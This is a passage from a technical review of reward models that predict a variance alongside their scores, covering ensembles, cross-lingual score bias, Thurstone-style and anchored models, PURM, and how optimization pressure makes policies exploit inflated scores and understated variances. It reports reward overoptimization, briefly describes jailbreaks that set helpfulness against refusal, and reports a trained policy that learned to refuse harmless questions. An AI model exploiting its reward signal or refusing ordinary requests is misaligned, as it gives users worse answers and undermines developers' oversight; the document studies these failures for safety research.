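The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs with different random seeds, initial head weights and training batches. Lou and colleagues tried two measures of its uncertainty. The first is the largest gap between any two of the three rewards. If the models give a response 6, 6.5 and 9, the gap is 3. The second treats each model's five variances as a vector and takes the length of the longest of the three vectors.

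Only the gap measures disagreement between the models. If one of the three models gives a reward of 3 and another gives 9, but all three predict small variances, the other measure stays small.

Both measures were higher on the multiplication problems than on familiar data, and filtering by the gap also improved accuracy on the held-out prompts. Best-of-n sampling with either URM or URME improved a policy's win rate as n increased, but that result is mostly evidence about the scores. The three models share a starting reward model and ratings, so they may also share errors that the gap would not reveal.

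### Variances in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) later applied URM's variance to a kind of error unrelated to response quality. The study gave four reward models and four prompted language models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Professional translators translated the text, so an unbiased evaluator would give every version the same score.

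The reward models tended to give higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of a large web archive was −0.81. One model scored the same response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. A policy could exploit this bias by switching languages without improving its answers.

Most evaluators still ranked responses well within each language, so ordinary accuracy tests would miss the bias. URM was an exception. Its accuracy on chat prompts fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, only slightly better than guessing, yet its average score was higher in Hebrew.

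Zhou and colleagues also found that URM's predicted variance tended to rise with its score. The rank correlation was 0.58 across individual responses and 0.43 across the averages for the 23 languages, though with so few languages the second figure is barely distinguishable from chance. A positive correlation is helpful because an uncertainty penalty would then offset part of the inflation.

The study's URM has the same name as the Hugging Face checkpoint that Lou and colleagues trained with the sampled loss. If it is the same model, training gave its σ no information about the size of the errors. The correlation could arise simply because the mean and σ depend on the same hidden state. Rank correlations also ignore scale, so they don't show whether the variance is large enough to affect a score.

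To be useful, the variance has to be higher for overrated responses than for good responses with the same score. A variance that rises with the score does not necessarily meet this requirement. If it were exactly proportional to the score, a penalty would shrink every score by the same percentage and leave the ranking unchanged. Zhou and colleagues compared the variance with the scores but did not compare it with the errors in those scores.

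They also treated the five attributes as an ensemble and measured the spread between their means. This spread correlated even more strongly with the score, at 0.73 across languages and 0.92 across responses. But the attributes measure different things. A short, excellent answer should score high on helpfulness and low on verbosity, and the spread between those scores doesn't indicate whether either prediction is wrong.

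### Predicted spread and human disagreement

URM's variance might measure disagreement between annotators even if it doesn't measure model uncertainty. Researchers have tested this idea on other models, using the dataset's individual ratings, including the outliers that its creators later removed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of about 12,000 pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict how often annotators would choose each of the five ratings. They counted a response as divisive if the model assigned high probability to both the lowest and the highest rating.

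This model distinguished pairs with strong disagreement from pairs with broad agreement at an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.573 and 0.582 for two variance heads that learned from comparisons. Even 0.648 is modest, given that the model was trained on every annotator's ratings and tested on pairs from the same dataset. URM learned from only the cleaned ratings, so it had less information about disagreement.

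Asking a language model for ratings doesn't work much better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a language model's possible ratings with the spread of human ratings for 1,000 responses from the same dataset. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

An accurate estimate of disagreement would mostly reflect taste. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

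A single normal distribution also has the wrong shape for many responses. Wang and colleagues found that 28% of responses had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. If half of the annotators choose 0 and half choose 4, the best normal distribution is centered on 2, which nobody chose. Its variance of 4 is still correct, so the shape doesn't matter for a penalty that uses only the variance. It does matter for some other methods, such as the interval method from Pan and colleagues, which guarantees coverage for individual responses only if the ratings have a single peak.

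Wang and colleagues avoided assuming a shape for the score distribution by training a small diffusion network that turns random noise into possible attribute scores for a response. Repeated draws show the predicted distribution. The draws formed separate clusters for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings, and for 38% of those on which annotators nearly agreed. The predicted distribution therefore reflects disagreement to some extent, but with many false positives. Wang and colleagues did not run the same test on URM.

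They also tested whether the predicted distribution improves decisions. Letting the reward model decline to answer on the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 on another. Their measure of uncertainty was mostly the chance that the lower-ranked response was really better. That chance depends on the gap between the mean scores as well as on the spread, so the improvement can't be attributed to the spread alone.

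Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each score tests an uncertainty penalty more directly. This helped in every reported best-of-n setting, but never by more than 0.4 points. With 32 candidates per prompt, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%.

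## Reward models that learn a variance from comparisons

Most preference data are comparisons, which the Gaussian likelihood loss can't use. A reward model can learn a variance from comparisons by treating each score as random and predicting which response wins. However, a comparison contains much less information about a variance than a rating does.

### The Thurstone model

The usual starting point is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 to describe how people compare sensations. A person forms an impression of each item and chooses the one with the stronger impression, but the impressions vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose that the impressions of two responses are independent draws from normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The gap between them is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², so the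 first response wins with probability

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The denominator is the total standard deviation of the comparison. A response that leads by one point wins 84% of the votes if the total standard deviation is 1, and 69% if it is 2.

To build a reward model from this formula, a developer trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and minimizes −log P over the recorded choices. The Bradley-Terry model is similar, but it gives every score the same fixed amount of noise, so the network learns only the means.

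### What votes leave undetermined

If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the formula fits a lead of 0.52 points with a total standard deviation of 1. It fits a lead of 5.2 points with a total standard deviation of 10 equally well. In this invented example, an uncertainty penalty subtracts half the variance from each score:

| Response | Mean | Variance | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
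| A, small scale | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| B, small scale | 0 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| A, large scale | 5.2 | 80 | −34.8 |
| B, large scale | 0 | 20 | −10.0 |

The penalty favors A on the small scale and B on the large one, although both scales predict exactly the same votes.

This is one case of a general result. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a constant to all the means does not change any predicted preference, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. They call the model non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited comparisons would not determine its parameters.

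Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids part of the problem. If the means and standard deviations all grow tenfold, so do the penalized scores, and their ranking stays the same. But the scale still matters in reinforcement learning, where multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by ten.

The scale can also differ between prompts. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so multiplying the means and standard deviations for one prompt by ten would not change any predicted vote. Filtering out the half of a dataset with the highest variance could then discard prompts that merely have a large scale. In practice, the prompts share one network, which ties their scales together.

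Another difficulty is that when μ₁ equals μ₂, the predicted split is 50/50 whatever the variances are. The contested response from earlier, which half of the annotators rated 2 and half rated 8, would split the votes evenly against a response that everyone rates 5. Two responses that everyone rates 5 would also split the votes evenly.

The vote share for a single pair also depends on the two variances only through their sum, so it can't show which response has the noisier score. Comparing them with other responses to the same prompt could help. For k responses, the model has 2k − 2 unknowns once the developer fixes the scale and the zero point, and annotators can vote on k(k − 1)/2 pairs. It takes at least four responses, all compared with one another, to have as many vote shares as unknowns. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, which provide one vote share for two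 unknowns.

According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), Thurstone's general model has too many parameters, and Thurstone proposed several ways to constrain the variances and correlations. A common choice is to set every item's variance to 1, as *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does. This works well for ranking items, but it removes the differences in variance that a variance head is supposed to learn.

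### How hard labels make the variance collapse

A hard label records only the winner of a comparison. The following table gives the loss, −log P, for a pair in which the two means differ by one point:

| Total standard deviation | Loss if the ranking is correct | Loss if the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.78 |

Reducing the variance always lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair, so the best variance is zero. If the pair is wrongly ranked, the loss instead keeps falling as the variance grows, and approaches 0.69 as the predicted probability approaches 50%.

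With ratings, the best variance for a single label is the squared residual, so the variance collapses only if the mean comes very close to the label. With hard comparison labels, the variance can collapse whenever the chosen response has the higher mean, even if both scores are far from what annotators would give. A network that can memorize which response won each comparison can therefore reduce all its variances on the training data.

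Comparisons push the variance toward zero less strongly than ratings do, though. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the total standard deviation is 0.29 when the lead equals one standard deviation and 0.01 when it equals three. With ratings and a residual of zero, this derivative stays at 1 however small the variance becomes. The loss for comparisons also can't fall below zero, and the network can reduce it by widening the leads instead of shrinking the variances. The reward model will therefore probably learn variances that are too small relative to its leads, but not necessarily close to zero.

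Training for a single epoch limits memorization here too. If the better response wins 70% of the time across many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts 70%.

The same incentive exists without a normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale and computes the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's. Moving some of the chosen response's probability from one rating to the next higher one never reduces its chance of winning. Training therefore pushes chosen responses toward the top rating and rejected ones toward the bottom, and a distribution entirely on one rating has no variance. The paper presents this separation as an advantage and also recommends the variance as a measure of confidence, but the variance becomes less informative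 as the separation increases.

### What soft labels change

A soft label records the fraction of annotators who chose each response. If q is the fraction that chose the first response, the loss becomes

−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P equals q. For a 70/30 split and a lead of one point, the best total standard deviation is 1.9. Halving it raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.69, so the variance no longer collapses while the lead stays the same.

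Soft labels determine only the ratio of the lead to the total standard deviation, not the overall scale. They also require several votes on each pair. With three annotators, a pair whose true split is 70/30 gets a unanimous vote 37% of the time, and a unanimous soft label is the same as a hard one.

A reward model can benefit from soft labels without predicting a variance. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotations per comparison. They measured the average cross-entropy loss on test labels, where lower is better. Soft labels reduced it from 0.90 to 0.58 on RewardBench and from 0.91 to 0.66 on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. However, soft labels from HelpSteer2 increased it from 0.67 to 0.73 on PPE-P. A Bradley-Terry model represents a close vote by giving the two responses similar scores, so it can predict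 disagreement about a pair but not whether a noisy response caused it.

### Distributional preference learning

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed learning a distribution of scores from comparisons to detect hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received.

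Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes a response one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it improves the response by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer the response without it. The researchers prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count, which ignores how much each person gains or loses.

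One test of distributional preference learning used a dataset that combines two kinds of comparison. Some annotators were told to prefer helpful and honest responses, and others to prefer responses that did not comply with harmful requests. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's refusals, work by making these two aims conflict. The learned distributions reflected the conflict, and scoring responses pessimistically greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the jailbroken response.

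This is a good use of a variance that measures label noise, because the training data contained the disagreement that the variance had to detect. A flaw that no annotator had seen would not produce such disagreement. Even on familiar data, comparisons may provide little information about disagreement. The two variance heads that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons detected divisive pairs only slightly better than chance.

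### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

Sun and colleagues applied a variance learned from comparisons to reinforcement learning. Their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each response. It predicts a preference by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over the possible gaps z between the two scores:

p = ∫ sigmoid(z) · N(z | μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²) dz.

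The integral has no exact solution, so Sun and colleagues estimate it with random draws. A standard approximation, used by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, makes its behavior easier to see:

p ≈ sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the lead and v is the sum of the two variances. The 1 under the root represents the fixed noise in the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the scores a natural unit, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten does change the predictions. But the 1 hardly matters when the variances are large, and a single vote share still fits many combinations of lead and variance.

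Sun and colleagues show that the loss reduces the variance on correctly ranked pairs and increases it on wrongly ranked ones. They consider this desirable because the reward model becomes less confident where it is wrong. However, the loss corrects the mean more weakly when the variance is larger, as it does with ratings. For a pair ranked wrongly by one point, raising the total standard deviation from 0 to 10 reduces the gradient with respect to the difference in means from 0.73 to 0.09. Once training has corrected a pair's ranking, the loss starts reducing its variance.

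PURM ranked 84.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for the average of five standard models.

Sun and colleagues don't use σ itself as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's score distribution overlaps with the distributions of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

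The overlap between two distributions is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses.

### Flipped labels and unfamiliar subjects

In one test of this measure, Sun and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of the training pairs. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The uncertainty of two ensemble methods did not follow this pattern.

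This result would be expected from the means alone. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward difference for an otherwise clear preference is 2.2. It falls to 0.85 with 30% flipped and to zero with half flipped. If every σ stayed at 1, the overlap within a pair would rise from 0.55 to 0.91 and then to 1. The test therefore doesn't show that PURM learned anything useful in σ. Disagreement between an ensemble's members measures model uncertainty, and flipped labels are label noise, so an ensemble that ignores them hasn't failed.

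A similar problem affects the test on unfamiliar data. PURM's overlap was lower on RewardBench's chat prompts than on the five datasets in mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, while the ensemble methods gave similar uncertainty on all of them. But a reward model that can't distinguish good responses from bad ones in an unfamiliar subject may give them similar mean scores, which would increase the overlap even if σ were constant.

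Sun and colleagues did not report a harder test, which would compare PURM's uncertainty on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs with its uncertainty on the "Chat Hard" pairs. PURM ranked 96% of the ordinary pairs correctly but only 50% of the hard pairs, which is no better than guessing. Higher uncertainty on the hard pairs would have been evidence that the measure detects errors instead of unfamiliar subjects.

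### Training a policy against PURM

Sun and colleagues then used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, subtracting ten times the overlap from each mean score. They compared its responses with GPT-4o's, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The starting policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

| Reward model | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five standard models, combined in three ways | 896 | 47.0% to 50.3% |
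| Multi-head ensemble | 832 | 40.7% |
| Standard, with augmented training data | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM reached the highest win rate and peaked latest, although the five-model ensembles peaked almost as late. Its win rate still fell after step 960, so the penalty delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. When Sun and colleagues set the penalty to zero, PURM performed about as well as the standard reward model, so the gain came from the penalty, not from better mean scores. A penalty five times as large prevented the policy from learning a stable strategy.

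The policy trained with the standard reward model had learned to refuse harmless questions, such as how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the PURM policy answered them. The judge could have missed other kinds of overoptimization, such as padded answers, because its instructions were not to penalize responses for being long or for breaking off abruptly.

The most direct evidence on learned variance is a run in which Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of σ instead of the overlap. This gave a lower win rate and an earlier peak than the overlap penalty. Part of the difference could come from the size of the penalty. Overlap lies between 0 and 1 while σ has the units of the score, so a weight that suits one may not suit the other. *RewardUQ* compares uncertainty methods but covers only ensembles and Bayesian reward models, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

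### A penalty that spares extreme scores

Sun and colleagues chose the overlap because a score with a large σ can still be clearly higher than all the others. This reasoning is sound if the predicted distributions are correct. But under optimization pressure, a score far above the others may be an error that the policy has learned to exploit, and the overlap penalty is smallest for such scores.

In the following example, every other response has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, and the penalty is ten times the overlap, as in the PPO run:

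| Mean score | σ | Overlap | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | −10.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.775 | −7.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.135 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.519 | −1.2 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.135 | −5.4 |

A response that scores 4 leads an ordinary one by 4 points before the penalty and by 12.6 points after it. The penalty works like a bonus for unusual scores, so even a response that scores −4 ends up ahead of an ordinary one. A larger σ reduces the penalty for responses with an ordinary score. The penalty favors the response with the smaller σ, as an uncertainty penalty should, only between the two high-scoring responses.

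The example is extreme because all the other responses have the same mean. If their means varied with a standard deviation of 2, the pattern would be the same, with a penalty of 7.1 for a score of 0 and 2.6 for a score of 4 or −4.

An inflated score with a small σ is the most dangerous error for any uncertainty penalty, and this penalty favors such errors more than no penalty would. The better win rate is therefore hard to explain. σ may have been large for many of the responses that exploited the reward model, in which case the learned variance was useful. The penalty may also have changed the rewards in some other helpful way. Repeating the run with the same overlap formula but a constant σ would help separate these explanations.

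### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues solve the problem of scale by adding labels for individual responses. They label each response by whether its quality exceeds each of two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which in effect sorts responses into bad, normal and good. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability that it exceeds a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s).

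Let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the two chances. Solving the two equations gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

In an example with thresholds at −1 and 1, 84% of annotators place one response above −1 and 16% place it above 1. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For a second response, the shares are 69% and 31%, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Annotators comparing the two responses directly would split evenly, which would reveal neither standard deviation. The thresholds work like two reference responses whose scores are known exactly.

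The full loss is the soft-label loss on comparisons plus 0.1 times the loss on anchor labels. Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both datasets grow. The guarantee covers average error on responses like those in the training data, so it doesn't extend to responses that a policy discovers later. It is also very weak for a language model, because the error bound shrinks more slowly when the hidden state has more dimensions. With 3,000 dimensions and moderately smooth functions, ten times as much data would reduce the bound by less than 1%.

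In simulations where the true means and variances were known, the two-anchor model recovered both, unlike models that learned only from comparisons. It kept a clear advantage even when Fang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

### Anchor labels from other models

The language experiments used the MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM datasets. In PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models instead of people. Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with evenly split votes, which removed the comparisons with the most disagreement.

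Existing preference datasets often lack anchor labels, so the researchers generated them with other models. One source was Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model, and the others were two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. They placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

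| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, hard labels | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 87.6% |

Anchors helped on MultiPref and made little difference on HelpSteer2. Adding a variance without anchors also improved accuracy in both columns, but with 1-billion-parameter models it reduced accuracy on three of the four datasets. Fang and colleagues report that Evan Frick's 2025 thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, had already briefly noted the identification problem and found similar performance with and without a variance.

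Some of the gain from anchors may come from copying a better model. Skywork's anchor scores alone reached 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any reward model in the table. Copying can't explain all of the gain, because the reward model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own 81.7%. But none of the baselines learned from the anchor labels. A mean-only reward model trained on the same labels would have shown how much the variance itself contributed.

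The source of the labels also affects what the variance means. The proof assumes that anchor labels and votes come from the same distribution of human judgments. If a reward model supplies the anchor labels, repeated labels for a response would never differ, because the model gives each response one score. With thresholds at 3 and 7, half of the annotators would call the contested response bad and half would call it good, but a reward model that predicts their average of 5 would always call it normal. The anchor loss is then lowest with a variance near zero, although the annotators' ratings have a variance of 9. Soft labels from comparisons favor a larger variance, so the final variance is a compromise between the two.

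Fang and colleagues mention that human annotators could supply the anchor labels instead. But labeling a response bad, normal or good is rating it on a three-point scale, so the developer would be collecting ratings after all, and would need several per response to measure disagreement directly.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, argue that binary choices are not enough to learn a continuous distribution of rewards. They instead train a small additional network, using an existing reward model's scores with artificial noise added as labels. They first remove the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, about a quarter of the data. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also discards the clearest evidence of where the reward model makes mistakes, and a variance would need that evidence to flag them.

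### Anchored reward models under optimization pressure

Fang and colleagues also tested their 3-billion-parameter reward models, trained on MultiPref, under optimization pressure. The policy had 1 billion parameters, and the gold model was UltraRM, a public 13-billion-parameter reward model. In best-of-n with up to 64 samples, the anchored models selected better responses than all the baselines, and those with Skywork anchors did best. In PPO, the anchored models stayed stable throughout training.

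The baselines performed similarly in best-of-n but differed in PPO, where the gold score deteriorated quickly with the mean-and-variance model without anchors and with the Bradley-Terry model trained on hard labels. Fang and colleagues did not report the same rapid decline for the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, which has no variance output. In this experiment, adding a variance without fixing its scale did not protect against overoptimization.

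Fang and colleagues tested the variance by ranking best-of-n candidates by a quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. The 10th percentile, for example, is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Lower quantiles gave better gold scores, which is evidence that the anchored variance helps identify overrated responses. But the optimization pressure was mild, since best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 3.2, about a third of the highest that Gao and colleagues tested with best-of-n. Fang and colleagues describe the quantile scores only for best-of-n, so better predicted means may explain the stability of the PPO runs more than any variance penalty does.

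## What optimization does to errors in the predicted variance

A policy trained against a penalized score optimizes two learned outputs, the mean and the variance. A response can earn a high penalized score because it is good, because its predicted mean is too high, or because its predicted variance is too small, and training rewards all three cases equally.

### The selection argument

The case against relying on a predicted variance under optimization pressure has five steps:

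1. The policy maximizes μ − kσ, where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the predicted standard deviation and k sets the strength of the penalty.
2. The reward model learned both μ and σ from limited data, so both contain errors.
3. An inflated μ and an understated σ both raise the penalized score.
4. Selecting for a high penalized score therefore favors responses with an inflated μ and an understated σ.
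5. The predicted variance is then least reliable on the responses that the policy learns to write, which are the ones that the penalty is supposed to police.

The argument shows that selection makes the predicted variance less reliable, but it doesn't show by how much. If true quality, the error in the score and the error in the penalty are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, then each extra point of penalized score brings, on average, 0.44 points of quality, 0.44 points of inflated score and 0.11 points of understated penalty. Stronger selection therefore makes the predicted variance less accurate, but quality keeps rising. Selection does serious harm only under further conditions, such as when a rare kind of response has much larger errors than the rest.

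The usual design of a variance head makes such cases more likely, because the model predicts both the mean and the variance from the same hidden state. If the hidden state doesn't represent a defect in the response, the defect lowers neither the mean nor the confidence attached to it.

The two errors then occur together, which strengthens the selection effect. If their correlation is 0.5 in the example with normal errors, each extra point of penalized score brings only 0.36 points of quality.

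### A best-of-n example

In this invented example, every response has a true reward of 0, so every high score is an error. For the 99% of responses that are ordinary, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the variance head correctly predicts 1. For the 1% that are misjudged, the errors have a standard deviation of 3, but the head predicts 0.5. The penalty is one predicted standard deviation.

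A best-of-1,000 sample contains about ten misjudged responses. The best of the 990 ordinary ones typically scores about 3.2, or 2.2 after the penalty. A misjudged response beats that if it scores above 2.7 before the penalty. Each has an 18% chance of doing so, so at least one of the ten usually does. If the head had reported their standard deviation correctly, each would have needed a score above 5.2 and had only a 4% chance of reaching it.

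Averaging over the possible scores of the best ordinary response gives the chance that a misjudged response wins:

| Samples | No penalty | Penalty, misreported | Penalty, correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 18% | 22% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 83% | 34% |

The misreported variance makes the penalty worse than useless, because it takes more from ordinary responses than from misjudged ones. Strengthening the penalty makes this worse. For 1,000 samples, the results are:

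| Penalty in standard deviations | Misreported | Correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 83% | 34% |
| 2 | 89% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.1% |

A developer who notices overoptimization and responds by raising k would therefore get the opposite of the intended effect.

All the true rewards in this example are equal, so selecting a misjudged response does no harm. If misjudged responses were one point worse than ordinary ones, and their scores dropped by one point as a result, one would still be selected 65% of the time at n = 1,000. The selected response would then be 0.65 points worse on average than an ordinary one, compared with 0.01 points for a randomly chosen response.

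An ordinary calibration check could easily miss the problem. In the original example, the squared errors average 1.08 over random responses, close to the average predicted variance of 0.99. Grouping responses by predicted variance would expose the misjudged ones here, but in real data they might be hidden among many accurately scored responses with the same low predicted variance. Calibrated intervals have a similar limitation, because their usual guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with the calibration examples, and selected responses are not.

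### Deriving the size of the penalty

The developer usually tunes the strength of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues instead derive it from the KL coefficient β by assuming that an adversary chooses the reward. The adversary can replace the reward model's predicted distribution with a worse one, but β times the KL divergence between the two counts against the adversary.

If the predicted distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by some amount δ and leave the variance alone. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is δ²/2σ², so the adversary minimizes

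μ − δ + βδ²/2σ².

The minimum is at δ = σ²/β, and substituting this value gives an effective reward of

μ − σ²/2β.

A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point and also makes the penalty larger. With β at 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 gives a response a penalty of 5 points. Halving the standard deviation cuts the penalty to a quarter, or 1.25 points. For the misjudged responses, a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 3 reduces the penalty from 45 points to 1.25, a factor of 36.

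The same formula follows from a calculation without an adversary. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(score/β), so in a large group of responses whose score errors are normal with variance σ², the errors alone multiply the group's total probability by exp(σ²/2β²) before normalization. Subtracting σ²/2β from every score in the group cancels this factor. If all the variances are correct, no group gains probability just because its scores are noisy. If the head reports a standard deviation of s instead of σ, a factor of exp((σ² − s²)/2β²) remains.

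The formula's penalty for uncertain scores depends on assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation without one, which produces a bonus of σ²/2β instead, so the penalty is a modeling choice. For simplicity, they use the same β for the policy and the adversary. They did not test the formula in a training run.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that freely tuning the coefficient may compensate for poor calibration. This works when every predicted standard deviation is wrong by the same factor. If each is half what it should be, multiplying the coefficient by four restores the right penalties. But no single coefficient can correct the best-of-n example, where the misjudged responses need a penalty 36 times as large and the ordinary ones need no change.

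### Variance-aware policy optimization

Another approach leaves the scores unchanged and restricts how far the policy can move toward responses with uncertain scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, call this variance-aware policy optimization. Their version of the KL penalty multiplies each response's contribution by the variance of its score, so a change in probability is penalized more where the score is less certain.

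They illustrate the benefit with a choice between three responses, where the worst one has the noisiest score and so can easily look like the best. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and computed a policy from each. Policies that ignored the variances had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random, compared with 0.15% for policies that used them.

They also prove a more general result for a simpler constraint based on squared changes in probability. If the constraint is sized suitably, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the standard one to do worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent, zero-mean normal noise whose variance is known for every response.

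A small example shows why the last assumption matters. Measure rewards relative to the reference policy's average, and suppose that two responses each have a true reward of 1, with score errors that have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Ignoring the requirement that probabilities add up to one, the standard method shifts the policy toward each response in proportion to its score, and the variance-aware method divides each score by its variance first. The chance of ending up worse than the reference policy is then:

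| Method | Chance of a worse policy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26% |
| Variance-aware, correct variances | 15% |
| Variance-aware, 3 reported as 0.5 | 34% |

With the wrong variance, the method concentrates on the response with the noisier score and does worse than the standard method. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for a reward model, because similar responses have similar hidden states and tend to share errors.

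The variance-aware method can help only where the variances differ between responses. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) ran simulations with 1,000 possible responses. When the variances were drawn between 3 and 100, the standard deviation of the policy's true reward was 0.04 with the variance-aware method and 0.13 with the standard one, at almost the same average reward. When they were drawn between 70 and 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. A variance head that predicts nearly the same value for every response would therefore bring little benefit.

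Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method on language models, training 80 policies with each method in seven settings. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods, but the variance-aware policies were more consistent. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six settings, this share fell by as much as 29 percentage points, though in at least one it fell by 7 points or less.

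In those six settings, a prompted language model gave each response an interval of possible scores. The training reward was a random draw from the interval, and the true reward was its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero and had known variances, so these experiments could not show what happens when the variances are wrong. The GPT-2 experiment is a better test because its true rewards came from a separate, larger reward model. However, the variances in that experiment came from disagreement within the ensemble, not from a variance head.

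### Limiting the search with a KL penalty

One reply to the selection argument is that the KL penalty stops the policy from finding the worst errors. With ten samples in the best-of-n example, the KL divergence is 1.4 and a misjudged response wins only 4% of the time, so the understated variance hardly matters at that optimization pressure.

How well this works in reinforcement learning depends on β. The factor exp((σ² − s²)/2β²) gives the share of misjudged responses in the optimal policy's output, assuming the penalty σ²/2β and a very large number of possible responses:

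| β | Variance correctly reported | Misreported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The KL penalty works at a β of 2 and fails almost completely at 0.5. The β at which it stops working depends on the size of the unreported errors, which the developer doesn't know.

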